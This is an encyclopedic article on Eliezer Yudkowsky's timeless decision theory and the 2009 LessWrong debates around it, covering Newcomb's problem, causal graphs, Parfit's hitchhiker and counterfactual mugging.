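# Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory on LessWrong in 2009

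## Newcomb's problem and the demand that rational agents win

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American artificial intelligence (AI) researcher. An agent that follows TDT chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation it runs, wherever that computation runs or someone predicts its result. TDT belongs to decision theory, the study in philosophy and mathematics of what makes one choice more rational than another. Yudkowsky first mentioned the theory, before it had a name, on the blog Overcoming Bias in January 2008. Most of the early argument about it took place in 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI.

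The theory grew out of a dispute over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to his colleagues in 1969.

### One puzzle, two rules

Yudkowsky's January 2008 post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* describes a superintelligence from another galaxy, Omega, that sets two boxes in front of you. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only box B (one-boxing). Omega has put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that you would take only box B. It has already flown off, so nothing you do now can change what the box holds. In this version, Omega had been right in all 100 games so far. Yudkowsky changed the record to 99 out of 100 in an April 2009 retelling, and the calculations below use that figure.

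| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should judge an act by what it physically causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities of the outcomes depend on the option, and a causal theorist takes that dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential. Suppose you think that box B is full with probability p, which your choice cannot affect. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. The second box adds $1,000 whatever p is, so a follower of CDT takes both. Under this reasoning, which philosophers call dominance, an agent should take an option if it is better in every state of the world and the agent cannot affect which state obtains.

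Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should judge an act by the outcomes it is evidence for. Taking only box B is strong evidence that Omega foresaw it. The chance that the box is full, given that you one-box, is 0.99, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000. The chance given that you two-box is only 0.01, so two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box.

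In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) put the two rules into everyday English. A causal theorist looks for the act that should have a good physical effect, and an evidential theorist looks for the act she would be glad to learn she had taken.

The rules conflict even when the predictor is much less reliable than Omega. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) worked out how reliable it has to be. If r is the small prize divided by the large one, here 0.001, EDT favours one-boxing when the predictor's estimated reliability, averaged over the cases where you one-box and where you two-box, exceeds (1 + r)/2, or 0.5005. A friend who guesses your choices slightly better than a coin would be good enough. Lewis himself would take the thousand however reliable the predictor was.

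EDT collects the million but has trouble with another case, which Yudkowsky illustrated with chewing gum. In his example, a study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of those who do not. A second study finds a gene that makes people both prone to abscesses and fond of gum. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die; among everyone else, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers do. Gum therefore protects people in both groups. But the decision to chew is evidence of carrying the gene, so on the usual reading EDT recommends against it, giving up real protection to avoid bad news. (Some defenders of EDT argue that a careful evidential agent would chew, but they also believe that the same defence leads to two-boxing.) CDT correctly recommends chewing. Anyone who wants to take one box and also chew the gum therefore needs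 a third theory. According to Yudkowsky, the common view in 2008 was that arguments for one-boxing were easy to find but a good formal theory behind them was not.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The same conflict arises in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a more familiar game in which two players who cannot communicate and will never meet again each choose to cooperate or defect. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* used the following payoffs, with your score first and the other player's second.

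| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 5 / 5 | 0 / 6 |
| You defect | 6 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

Defecting gains you one point whatever the other player does. You score 6 instead of 5 if they cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. Both players can reason like this, and if both do, they each score 1 when they could have scored 5.

Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is Newcomb's problem with different details. In his version, each prisoner can take or leave a thousand dollars, and gets a million if and only if the *other* leaves his thousand. The other prisoner replaces Omega because, if he is enough like you, he is in effect a replica of you facing the same choice, and his choice works as a prediction of yours. With the scores in the table, the sure gain from defecting is 1 and the other player's cooperation is worth 5 to you, so r is 0.2 and Lewis's threshold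 is 0.6. A follower of EDT therefore cooperates once she is more than 60% confident that the other player will choose as she does, while a follower of CDT defects at any level of confidence, even against an exact copy of herself. Lewis thought this should trouble people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too outlandish to matter, since prisoner's dilemmas are, in his phrase, "deplorably common in real life".

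### Envy, and Joyce's reply

In 2008 Yudkowsky described two-boxing as the dominant view among decision theorists, who explained the one-boxers' riches by saying that Omega pays people for being irrational. On this account Omega is like a rich eccentric who pays anyone who believes the sky is green.

*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* answers by distinguishing what Omega rewards from what other beings might reward. One being might reward people with a certain gene, whatever they choose. Another might reward people who list their options in English and pick the last in alphabetical order, but give nothing to someone who reaches the same option another way. A good reasoner might lose to either of them through no fault of her own. But Omega pays anyone it expects to take only box B, however they arrive at that choice. They could use EDT, a theory nobody has written down, or simply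 decide to take one box. An agent who loses only because of her choice could have won by choosing differently.

From this Yudkowsky drew the general principle that you may envy someone's genes or cheerful temperament, but if you envy her mere choice, something is wrong with your idea of rationality. "Just do the act you envy," he wrote. He also gave an example with higher stakes than money, in which your daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal, box A holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and box B may hold one with a 95% chance. He suggested that you would hope to find that the "reasonable" choice was box B alone. He thought this hope was strange for a rational person, since reasoning is supposed to find the best choice, not an excuse for it.

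Yudkowsky quoted the best-known reply, from James Joyce's book *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. In Joyce's version, a psychologist makes the prediction. Rachel takes the thousand dollars, Irene refuses it, and Irene is rich. When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich too, Rachel answers that she is the type who takes the money, and that the psychologist knew this and so never put the million in her account. A thousand was the most she could get, so she took it. Rachel can admit without embarrassment that she wishes she were more like Irene, in the sense that she wishes she had had Irene's options. But she does not endorse Irene's choice, because with those options she would still have taken the extra thousand.

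The reply works for Rachel as she stands in front of the money. If the million is not there, refusing the thousand leaves her with nothing, so being poorer than Irene does not show that she made a mistake at that moment. The problem is with the word "type". A gene or a sunny temperament would stay the same whatever Irene chose that day, but the type that the psychologist rewarded is only a readiness to refuse the thousand. Irene got her better options by being disposed to make exactly the choice that Rachel calls unreasonable, and it is hard to wish for that disposition while rejecting the choice. Yudkowsky seems to be right about which disposition is worth having, and Rachel concedes the point. Joyce still has an answer to the narrower question of what to do once your disposition is settled and the prediction has been made. Yudkowsky himself wrote that he had given no knockdown criticism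 of CDT.

Later critics challenged the use of winning as a test. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a review of a successor to TDT, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argued that taking both boxes is rational in a version where both are transparent, even though nearly everyone who takes one leaves with a million. Jesse Clifton and a co-author argued that "winning" gives very little guidance in choosing a decision theory without additional principles that do not rest on performance.

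### What an AI would make of itself

Yudkowsky worked on self-modifying AI, meaning programs that can rewrite their own code, and for such a program choosing a disposition is a practical matter. This connects to Newcomb's problem through precommitment, which means binding yourself in advance to an act you would otherwise not choose when the time comes. Causal theorists accept precommitment because, if you can bind yourself to one-boxing before Omega examines you, doing so physically causes Omega to fill the box, and CDT counts effects of that kind.

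An AI with access to its own source code can bind itself to a future choice more easily than a person can, by editing the code. Suppose the AI runs CDT and foresees a game with an Omega that is right 99 times in 100. If it leaves itself alone, it can expect about $11,000. If it first rewrites itself to one-box, it can expect about $990,000. The rewriting causes the difference, so CDT itself tells the AI to stop being an agent that two-boxes. If the AI expects problems of this general kind but doesn't know their exact form, a special rule for boxes isn't enough, and it needs a disposition that earns high rewards across the whole class. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could formally specify such an agent, and answered that he had done so. A designer can therefore ask what the AI would turn itself into, and consider building that in the first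 place.

A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent using it would not choose to replace it. CDT is not reflectively consistent when an agent can foresee a Newcomb problem. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky called precommitment "an expensive retreat to second-best" and took the need for it as a sign that the underlying rule is wrong.

The disadvantage is easy to see in a game that Yudkowsky borrowed from the philosopher Edward McClennen. Row moves first and either trusts Column or plays safe. Column then either honours the trust or exploits Row.

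| | Column honours | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4 / 3 | 1 / 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 |

Whichever move Row makes, Column scores higher by exploiting. Row can see this and plays safe, so both score 2, when Row could have scored 4 and Column 3. Column would gladly give up some of its score for a device that prevented it from exploiting. If the device reduced Column's score by 0.2, Column would finish with 2.8, which is more than 2 but less than the 3 it would get if Row trusted it without the device.

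A causal theorist can answer that paying to be bound is no sign of confusion. Unlike Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change his preferences, the causal agent expects its preferences to stay the same. It prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 both before and after Omega's visit, and it binds itself only to influence Omega, as Column does to influence Row. Yudkowsky replied that Omega predicts the resolute and the undecided equally well, so someone who takes one box on the spur of the moment gets the same million as someone who swore an oath beforehand. To the causal theorist, the timing still matters because only the early decision *caused* the million. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this returned the two sides to their original disagreement.

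In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory on the principle that a decision rule is not at fault for leading agents to disaster if this happens only when they cannot bind themselves to a choice in advance. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) argued that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that philosophers should reject it. If he is right, two-boxers lose one of the more natural excuses for ending up with less money in Newcomb's problem.

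EDT has the same problem, as Yudkowsky showed with a case he named Newcomb's Soda. A researcher gives you one of two sodas at random. One causes an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream and earns you a million dollars; the other causes a craving for vanilla and earns you nothing. You then choose an ice cream, and eating vanilla pays an extra $1,000. Of earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate had drunk the chocolate soda, and likewise for vanilla. A follower of EDT therefore expects $900,000 from choosing chocolate and $101,000 from choosing vanilla, so she eats chocolate. If she could have committed to a flavor before drinking, her commitment would have been no evidence about the soda, and she would have expected $501,000 from vanilla and $500,000 from chocolate. So she too would want to commit in advance, to prevent herself from making a choice that costs her $1,000 and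 gains her nothing.

### The slogan reconsidered

"Rational agents should win" was the motto of the January 2008 post, and on LessWrong it became "rationalists should win". In a follow-up, which *Seq Rerun Rationality is Systematized Winning* dates to 3 April 2009, Yudkowsky wrote that he might have to stop saying it, because readers had taken it to mean that anyone who claimed to be a rationalist would overcome every obstacle. He had meant it as a warning to people who lose repeatedly and console themselves with how reasonably they behaved. If supposedly irrational people beat you systematically and predictably, he wrote, you should reconsider what you count as rational. He tried other wordings, including "rationality is systematized winning".

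Several commenters objected that even the new wording was too strong. An agent acts on what it knows, so the most it can do is maximise its *expected* success, and a sound decision may still turn out badly. For example, if people can get rich only by winning a lottery, and tickets cost more than they return on average, every rich person will have made a bad bet. Other commenters had the opposite worry, that people would excuse a failed plan by insisting that its expected performance was excellent.

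The objection is fair against the slogan but weaker against the argument about Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers can predict before they start that they will probably leave with $1,000, so their loss is not bad luck. "Maximise expected success" also does not settle which boxes to take, because CDT and EDT both maximise an expected value but differ over which probabilities to use. The argument still works with one commenter's more modest claim that whatever loses systematically is not rationality, with an exception for beings who set out to reward irrationality as such. Yudkowsky wrote in December 2023 that he would have chosen more technical words if he had foreseen how far the phrase would spread without its context.

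### How the theory reached the public

For a year and a half after the first announcement, nobody outside Yudkowsky's circle could read the theory. In January 2008 he explained that he had shelved his write-up because it had begun to turn into a small book and he had more important books to write. He said he would resume it if someone would accept it as a PhD thesis.

On 20 July 2009 Yudkowsky published *Timeless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post subtitled "Problems I Can't Solve". It gave the theory a tentative name and asked for help with cases the theory did not cover. Someone at a summer project of the Singularity Institute, the non-profit where he worked, had asked whether any of his research could be handed to others, and this was the only part he could think of. He asked readers to assume that a solution for the simpler cases already existed. One reader compared this to Einstein asking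 for help with the temperature of black holes before publishing general relativity. Another pointed out that this was the write-up people had requested from him most often.

On 13 August, Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the site, posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He began by remarking that there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing his theory soon, then set out an alternative that later became known as updateless decision theory. In the comments, someone asked the people who used the abbreviation "TDT" so confidently what they thought they were talking about. Dai asked why Yudkowsky had never mentioned that the theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, since saying so would have saved people a lot of guessing. Logical uncertainty means not knowing the result of a computation even though you fully know its definition and inputs.

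Yudkowsky replied, "All right, fine," and posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* on 19 August. He described it as a list of starting ideas from which a reader with the right background could rebuild the theory. He still doubted that writing the book would be the best use of his time.

The summary did not satisfy everyone. In December 2009, in a thread about visiting fellowships at the Singularity Institute, a commenter called the theory "vaporware" and told Yudkowsky that an idea nobody has written down might as well not exist. He answered that Dai and some others had understood it well enough. A commenter whom he credited with solving one of the July problems then objected more carefully that the summary gave readers an intuitive grasp of the theory and some ideas for research, but not enough to look for flaws in it. Yudkowsky granted that parts were unfinished. His equation for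 the central rule contained a "black box" that he had not yet formalised, and he refused to use Greek letters to make it look more complete than it was. The Singularity Institute published his full-length paper in 2010.

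## How the theory computes a choice

Yudkowsky based his rule on the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who gave causal reasoning a mathematical form. TDT keeps almost all of Pearl's method but changes where the agent applies it.

### Causal graphs and surgery

A causal graph is a diagram of variables and arrows, in which the arrows show which variables help to determine which others. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*, explains the idea with a slippery pavement. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. Each variable depends directly only on those with arrows into it, so the probability of any full set of facts is a product of simple pieces (the bar means "given"):

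P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

Influences that the graph leaves out, such as a faulty valve in the sprinkler, are treated as background noise, and the noise at each variable must be unrelated to the noise at every other. If two variables are still correlated after you account for all the arrows, the graph is missing something.

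Some facts make others uninformative. Once you know that it isn't raining and the sprinkler is on, learning that it is July doesn't help you work out whether the pavement is wet. In Pearl's terms, rain and the sprinkler "screen off" the season from the wetness of the pavement.

Counterfactual surgery captures the difference between seeing something and making it happen. Seeing a wet pavement is evidence of rain, but wetting it yourself with a bucket isn't. To work out the bucket's effects, you delete the arrows into "wet" in the causal graph, set that variable to true and recompute only the variables downstream of it. The pavement becomes more likely to be slippery, while the probabilities of rain and of summer don't change.

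EDT and CDT differ in how they treat the act. A follower of EDT treats her act as an observation and updates her beliefs about its causes as well as its effects. A follower of CDT performs surgery on the act, cutting its links to its causes, so she updates only her beliefs about its effects. Yudkowsky remarked that the causal theorists he had read did not mention Pearl and took their counterfactuals as intuitively obvious, but that their intuitions matched Pearl's procedure.

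### Two calculators

Yudkowsky begins his argument for cutting the graph somewhere else with an example in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. One calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both set to compute 123 × 456. You know the exact starting state of each machine, but you have not done the multiplication. When you learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you can conclude that the Venus calculator does too, before light could have travelled from one to the other.

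If the planets had received two copies of a letter you had not read, the original letter would be a common cause, which would explain why opening one envelope told you about the other. If you had read the letter before it was sent, opening an envelope would teach you nothing. Your complete knowledge of the calculators should likewise make the two screens independent, yet they remain correlated. Neither screen affects the other, and you have already observed every physical cause they share. To obey Pearl's rules, the graph needs one more variable, the unknown result of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each screen.

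The 2010 paper illustrates the point with bets. Someone tells you that 678 × 987 is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each answer a 50% chance. Nobody who trusts the calculators would buy a ten-cent ticket that pays $100 if the first screen shows 669,186 and the second shows 669,168. If the screens were independent, that combination would have a 25% chance and the ticket would be a bargain.

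Yudkowsky meant that our uncertainty about the answer behaves like uncertainty about a cause, not that the answer physically acts on the calculators' screens. If two slightly unreliable calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, you treat all three as evidence about a single correct answer. This is a good argument about belief, whether or not anyone has a decision to make. It matters for decisions because an agent's choice is also the result of a computation, which another machine may be running or predicting.

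### The formula

A TDT agent chooses the action A that gives the highest value of this sum:

Σ over all outcomes O of U(O) × P(*this computation outputs A* □→ O | the rest of the universe)

U(O) is the utility of an outcome, a number for how good it is. The boxed arrow means "if it were the case that … then …", and the agent evaluates it by surgery. The phrase after the bar stands for the background that the agent takes as given. "This computation" is the very computation that is working out the sum, and Yudkowsky relied on a device from Kurt Gödel's logic to let a program refer to itself in this way. To use the formula, the agent does the following:

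1. It draws a causal graph in which the output of its own computation is a variable, with arrows to every place where that output makes a difference.
2. It conditions on the known starting state of the computation, including its own desires. This screens off whatever gave it those desires.
3. It sets the output to one of the available actions, cuts the arrows into the output and recomputes everything downstream, including events that have already happened.
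4. It repeats this for each action and picks the one with the highest expected utility.

A follower of CDT would cut the graph at her physical act, which is only one of the things downstream of the output.

### Four problems

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), posted a day after the summary, works through several standard cases. The table also includes the prisoner's dilemma between identical agents.

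| | CDT | EDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smokes | Abstains | Smokes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Won't pay, and dies | Won't pay, and dies | Pays, and lives |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT treats her act as independent of its causes, including the source code that Omega examined. She therefore calculates the same chance that box B is full whatever she does. The 2010 paper shows why this probability is wrong. Suppose Omega has filled the box in 63 of 100 earlier games. A causal agent who has not yet worked out her own decision thinks there is a 63% chance that it is full now, so she would also accept a $100 side bet that pays five for one if it is. But she is about to take both boxes, so box B is almost certainly empty and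 she loses the bet as well.

A TDT agent treats her act and Omega's prediction as both depending on the output of her decision computation. If she sets that output to "one box" and recomputes the causal graph, the box contains a million dollars. The 2010 paper illustrates this with Andy, a human mind running on a computer. The experimenters copy him at 7 a.m., run the copy to see what it chooses and fill the box accordingly. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. He and his copy can't disagree, just as two working calculators can't give different answers to the same multiplication. A causal agent who imagines taking one box and finding it empty is imagining that Andy and his copy choose differently.

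Yudkowsky argued that the story allows no other way to draw the arrows, answering the worry that he had drawn them to get the result he wanted. Your act and Omega's remain correlated even after you have inspected your own code, and neither causes the other, so they must share an ancestor that you have not observed. He invited readers to produce a different graph that fits the same facts. His argument is convincing when Omega runs a copy of you, but less so when a predictor relies on a looser resemblance.

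The smoking lesion problem has the same structure as the chewing-gum case. One gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. As with the gum, EDT advises against smoking and CDT rightly advises in favour of it. But a CDT agent uses only the average person's risk of cancer in her calculation, which is too low for someone who wants to smoke. A TDT agent first conditions on her own desires. Her desire to smoke is already evidence that she has the gene, so deciding to smoke gives her no further evidence of it, and she smokes.

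A commenter objected that everyone might want to smoke, with the gene only making the desire stronger. You could then know exactly how much you wanted a cigarette without knowing whether the gene had strengthened that desire. This weakens the claim that introspection reveals the gene, but it doesn't change the recommendation, because the gene is upstream of the output and surgery on the output doesn't change the gene's probability. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the theory as he had formulated it doesn't cover an agent who cannot observe her own desires.

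Both of the older rules fail in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying of thirst in a desert. A driver who is very good at reading people will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $100 once you are there. You are entirely selfish, nothing can force you to pay, and refusing will have no later consequences. Once in the city, a follower of CDT would refuse, because paying would cause nothing except the loss of $100. A follower of EDT would also refuse, because she would already know that she was safe, and paying would bring her no good news. The driver foresees this and leaves them both in the desert.

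A TDT agent in the city reasons that if her computation's output were "refuse", the driver would have left her in the desert. She has already observed that he rescued her, but the rescue depends on her output, so step 3 requires her to recompute it. She pays even though she never promised to or bound herself in advance. Yudkowsky added that she would pay even if she had not known about the driver's prediction when he made it, as long as the driver could show that it was reasonably accurate and not a lucky guess.

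In the prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy, both players run the same computation, so its output determines both moves. With the payoffs given earlier, a TDT agent compares 5 points for mutual cooperation with 1 point for mutual defection, and cooperates.

The theory is harder to apply to two different people than to two identical copies. Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, pointed out that he and Yudkowsky might share a decision computation only at a level so abstract that it no longer favoured either man's score. He therefore hesitated to identify himself with that computation, and preferred to reason that if he cooperated, Yudkowsky would too. He thought this was an equivalent way of stating the theory.

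Yudkowsky estimated that if the graph was set up correctly, the method would solve 95% of the problems of this kind he had seen in the literature.

### Why the agent needs surgery

Drescher gave an example of how an agent can go wrong if it simply supposes that it takes each action, deduces whatever follows and chooses the action with the best consequences. The agent can choose among actions A1, A2, A3 and so on, where A1 is worth 1, A2 is worth 2 and so on. It considers A7 and correctly values it at 7. Then it considers A6 and reasons: "Suppose I choose A6. I always choose the best action, and I know of one worth 7. So A6 must be worth at least 7." Each step is sound, but the conclusion is false because A6 is worth 6.

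The agent has treated a supposition about its choice as evidence about the reasoning behind it. Surgery prevents this by cutting the output off from everything that would normally determine it, including the comparison of values. Yudkowsky made the same distinction with the Kennedy assassination. If you learn that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, you conclude that someone else did, but if you ask what would have happened had Oswald not fired, you conclude that nobody would have shot him. An agent comparing its options needs to ask the second kind of question. Surgery may also stop an endless regress, since the agent would otherwise have to predict its own output to compute it.

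Wei Dai doubted that causal graphs were necessary for this. His own agent would write the world as a program, replace its own code with each possible action and see which version turned out best. It would never draw the faulty conclusion about A6. Yudkowsky agreed that graphs might be unnecessary for an agent that could run the whole universe except itself as a program. But a real agent is part of the universe, and even its transistors exert a gravitational pull on their surroundings, so it has to approximate. He wanted a precise rule for which inferences it could make while approximating, and Pearl had supplied one. He also said that a non-causal method for handling logical uncertainty would be very interesting if someone found one. The A6 example therefore shows that an agent must block certain inferences, but leaves open whether surgery is the only way to block them.

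Drescher's own proposal, "metacircular" decision theory, was a procedure for choosing which facts an agent should ignore when working out the consequences of its actions. Before evaluating those actions, the agent would select the set of facts to ignore that led to the best results. It would then use that set to reconsider the selection, and repeat this step until the answer stopped changing.

Yudkowsky objected that the agent already needs a decision theory to judge which set of facts leads to the best results, and that agents starting with different theories may end up with different ones. A CDT agent that begins the process at 7 a.m. will see the benefit of influencing any predictor that examines its code after 7, but not one that examined it earlier, because nothing it does now can physically affect that examination. It therefore settles on timeless reasoning for later predictions and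 causal reasoning for earlier ones, and by its own standard has no reason to change again. The procedure tests whether an agent using a theory would keep it, but doesn't specify a theory. Drescher accepted this, calling his proposal "hastily specified and too simpleminded to be correct", and said that TDT looked more promising than any other decision theory he knew of.

### Which computations depend on yours?

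All four solutions rely on a graph that somebody has already drawn correctly. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky admitted that he had no general method for drawing one. The difficult cases he listed were computations that depend on other computations, computations that are only loosely correlated, and computations that reason about others without simulating them. He called working out the causal structure of the world "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a human-level AI. This difficulty doesn't arise in philosophers' puzzles because the story supplies the structure. He thought CDT was worse off, since its defenders did not explain where their counterfactuals came from.

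Yudkowsky offered Drescher a definition of dependence, in which one computation depends on another if supposing different outputs for the second lets you infer new facts about the output of the first. Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (February 2010) showed that this definition is too broad.

Drescher's example starts from a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor simulates you seeing a million dollars in the large box, and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. Drescher then added a digit of pi that is too far along for you to calculate, so you give it a 10% chance of being zero. The predictor now fills the large box if either you would take only that box on seeing the million or the digit is zero, but not both. You then look at the large box and see the million.

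Supposing that you take one box implies that the digit of pi is not zero, and supposing that you take both implies that it is zero. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit depends on your choice, so surgery on your output also changes the digit. If you care enough about the digit being zero, then under TDT you should take both boxes to make it zero, even though nobody can choose a digit of pi.

Drescher asked readers to imagine many trials. The digit is zero in a tenth of them whatever people do, while one-boxers find the million nine times in ten and two-boxers one time in ten. Dai valued a zero digit at a billion dollars. By his figures, people disposed to one-box still get about $800,000 more on average than people disposed to two-box. One reader replied that everyone who sees the million and takes both boxes also gets the zero digit, so these people win the most. Drescher answered that if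 you were to take both boxes, the large box would probably have been empty, even though you can see that it isn't.

Yudkowsky called this an unfinished part of the theory and suggested two ways to fix it. One was to map which mathematical facts make other mathematical facts true. The other, which he preferred, was to separate what an agent learns by mathematical reasoning from what it learns by observation. You had to look in the box to learn that exactly one of Drescher's statements is true. The box's contents are a physical result of both your decision and the digit, so changing your decision should change the contents but not the digit.

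The second repair also handled a case Yudkowsky had not designed it for. Suppose Omega tells you that you and "Agent X" will make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma. Agent X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and Omega might have checked that you were going to defect too. Cooperating would not change what the paper says. If the agent treats Omega's report as an observation that depends on both moves, it doesn't conclude that its choice controls the paper. Yudkowsky conceded that the repair looked a bit ad hoc.

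Drescher was not convinced that anyone could clearly separate reasoning from observation. If a theorem-proving computer reports that a conjecture is true, you read the result off a screen, but you have presumably still learned some mathematics. A predictor could likewise simulate the universe from its starting conditions and tell you, as a mathematical result, that the box contains a million dollars. The original problem would then return even if you kept your eyes shut. He also asked why an agent that could reliably tell which mathematical facts depend on which others would need the rest of TDT, since it could check directly whether one-boxing leads to the million.

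Dai handled the example by having the agent choose its response without first taking into account that it sees the million, so that the digit never appears to depend on the choice. Drescher objected that this approach has the same difficulty, because someone still has to decide which parts of the world program are the agent's own computation, and a different decision brings back the argument for two-boxing. Dai answered that his agent would consider every possible world program and check which of them called it with the inputs it had received. The objection therefore applies to more than Yudkowsky's formulation, though it is most serious for his, because his definition of dependence gives a plainly wrong answer.

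In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky improved the case for the graphs more than the method of building them. He separated the diagrams from the decision rule, so that a causal theorist could accept his account of what Andy's choice reveals about the box and still reject his advice on what to choose. He also considered predictors that don't run a copy of Andy. Such a predictor might ignore details like the colour of the walls and take short cuts, much as the young Carl Friedrich Gauss summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time. If the short cut is provably reliable, Andy's decision and the prediction can share one variable, but if it is only very accurate, Yudkowsky drew an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction. He called his reasons for doing so "somewhat ad-hoc".

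Yudkowsky thought the underlying problem was that Pearl's graphs suit physical mechanisms better than mathematical proofs. If A implies B and B implies C, knowing A settles C at once, so the chain no longer behaves like a chain of causes. The fix he had sketched for Drescher needed a way to combine the two kinds of uncertainty. In the paper, he said an efficient way to do this was beyond its scope, and he postponed the formal statement of the decision algorithm.

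## The problems Yudkowsky could not solve

TDT gives the wrong answer to some problems even when the causal graph is correct, and no answer to others. In his July 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky described three problems he could not solve. They involve a coin that has already landed, a pie that ten agents divide by vote, and two players who each want to base their choice on how the other would respond to it.

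### A bet on a coin that has already landed

Omega tells you that it has just flipped a fair coin. Before the flip, it decided that on heads it would ask you for $1,000. On tails it would give you $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on heads. The coin came up heads, and Omega asks for the money.

Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that expected many offers like this would rewrite itself to pay. Yudkowsky therefore thought paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, but an agent using TDT refuses to pay.

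A TDT agent refuses to pay because surgery on its output cannot change the coin. Setting the output to "pay" does change Omega's prediction, which depends on the agent's computation, but the prediction affects the money only if the coin lands tails. The agent has seen heads and holds that result fixed, so it calculates −$1,000 for paying and $0 for refusing. The hitchhiker in the city has also seen that she was rescued, but her rescue depends on her output, so she recomputes it. Yudkowsky wanted to decide as if he had not yet seen the coin, but he had no formal rule for when an agent should do this. He noted that using an unknown digit of pi instead of a coin would cause the same problem.

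Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, had posed the problem in March 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging*. His Omega asks for $100 and would have paid $10,000, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Nesov ruled out some easy reasons to pay. You cannot sign a contract in advance that fines you for refusing, because you first hear of the game after the toss, and you will never meet Omega again. You also cannot console yourself that a copy of you in a parallel quantum world gets the prize, because the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them.

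Yudkowsky at first attributed the problem to Drescher's *Good and Real* and later corrected himself. The book contains a related problem, a version of Newcomb's problem in which you can see that the large box is empty. Drescher argued that you should still leave the $1,000 behind, for the sake of the million you would have found if a random event had gone the other way. He thought Nesov's version made the point more clearly.

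### Should you pay?

Many of Nesov's readers thought you should not pay. The simplest objection was that someone who refuses keeps $100 and someone who pays loses it, so paying cannot be winning. Another reader argued that Omega's game rewards a precommitment, which you can make only before the toss, but Omega asks for the money afterwards. By then you know how the coin landed, and a rational agent is supposed to use what it has learned.

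Yudkowsky replied that any agent that refused in situations like this would rewrite itself to pay, and that he spent little time on theories that agents abandon on reflection. His reply is strong for an agent that considers such offers before they arrive, but weaker for someone who first thinks about them when Omega is already asking. One commenter calculated that such a person should start paying only if the chance of another offer was above about 2%, since she would lose $100 now to gain an expected $4,950 if another offer came.

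Later commenters found a variant that is harder to dismiss. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 either way. Someone who cares only about the side she has seen refuses either way and gets nothing, so she cannot say that she merely avoided a bet that had gone badly.

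A commenter raised a different objection by inventing No-mega, an equally honest predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. Defenders of paying answered that, in the problem, you know Omega exists and have no evidence of No-mega. Their opponents replied that you need a policy before either predictor appears. The objection shows that the best policy depends on which predictors the world contains, but it doesn't show that you should refuse once you know which predictor you are dealing with.

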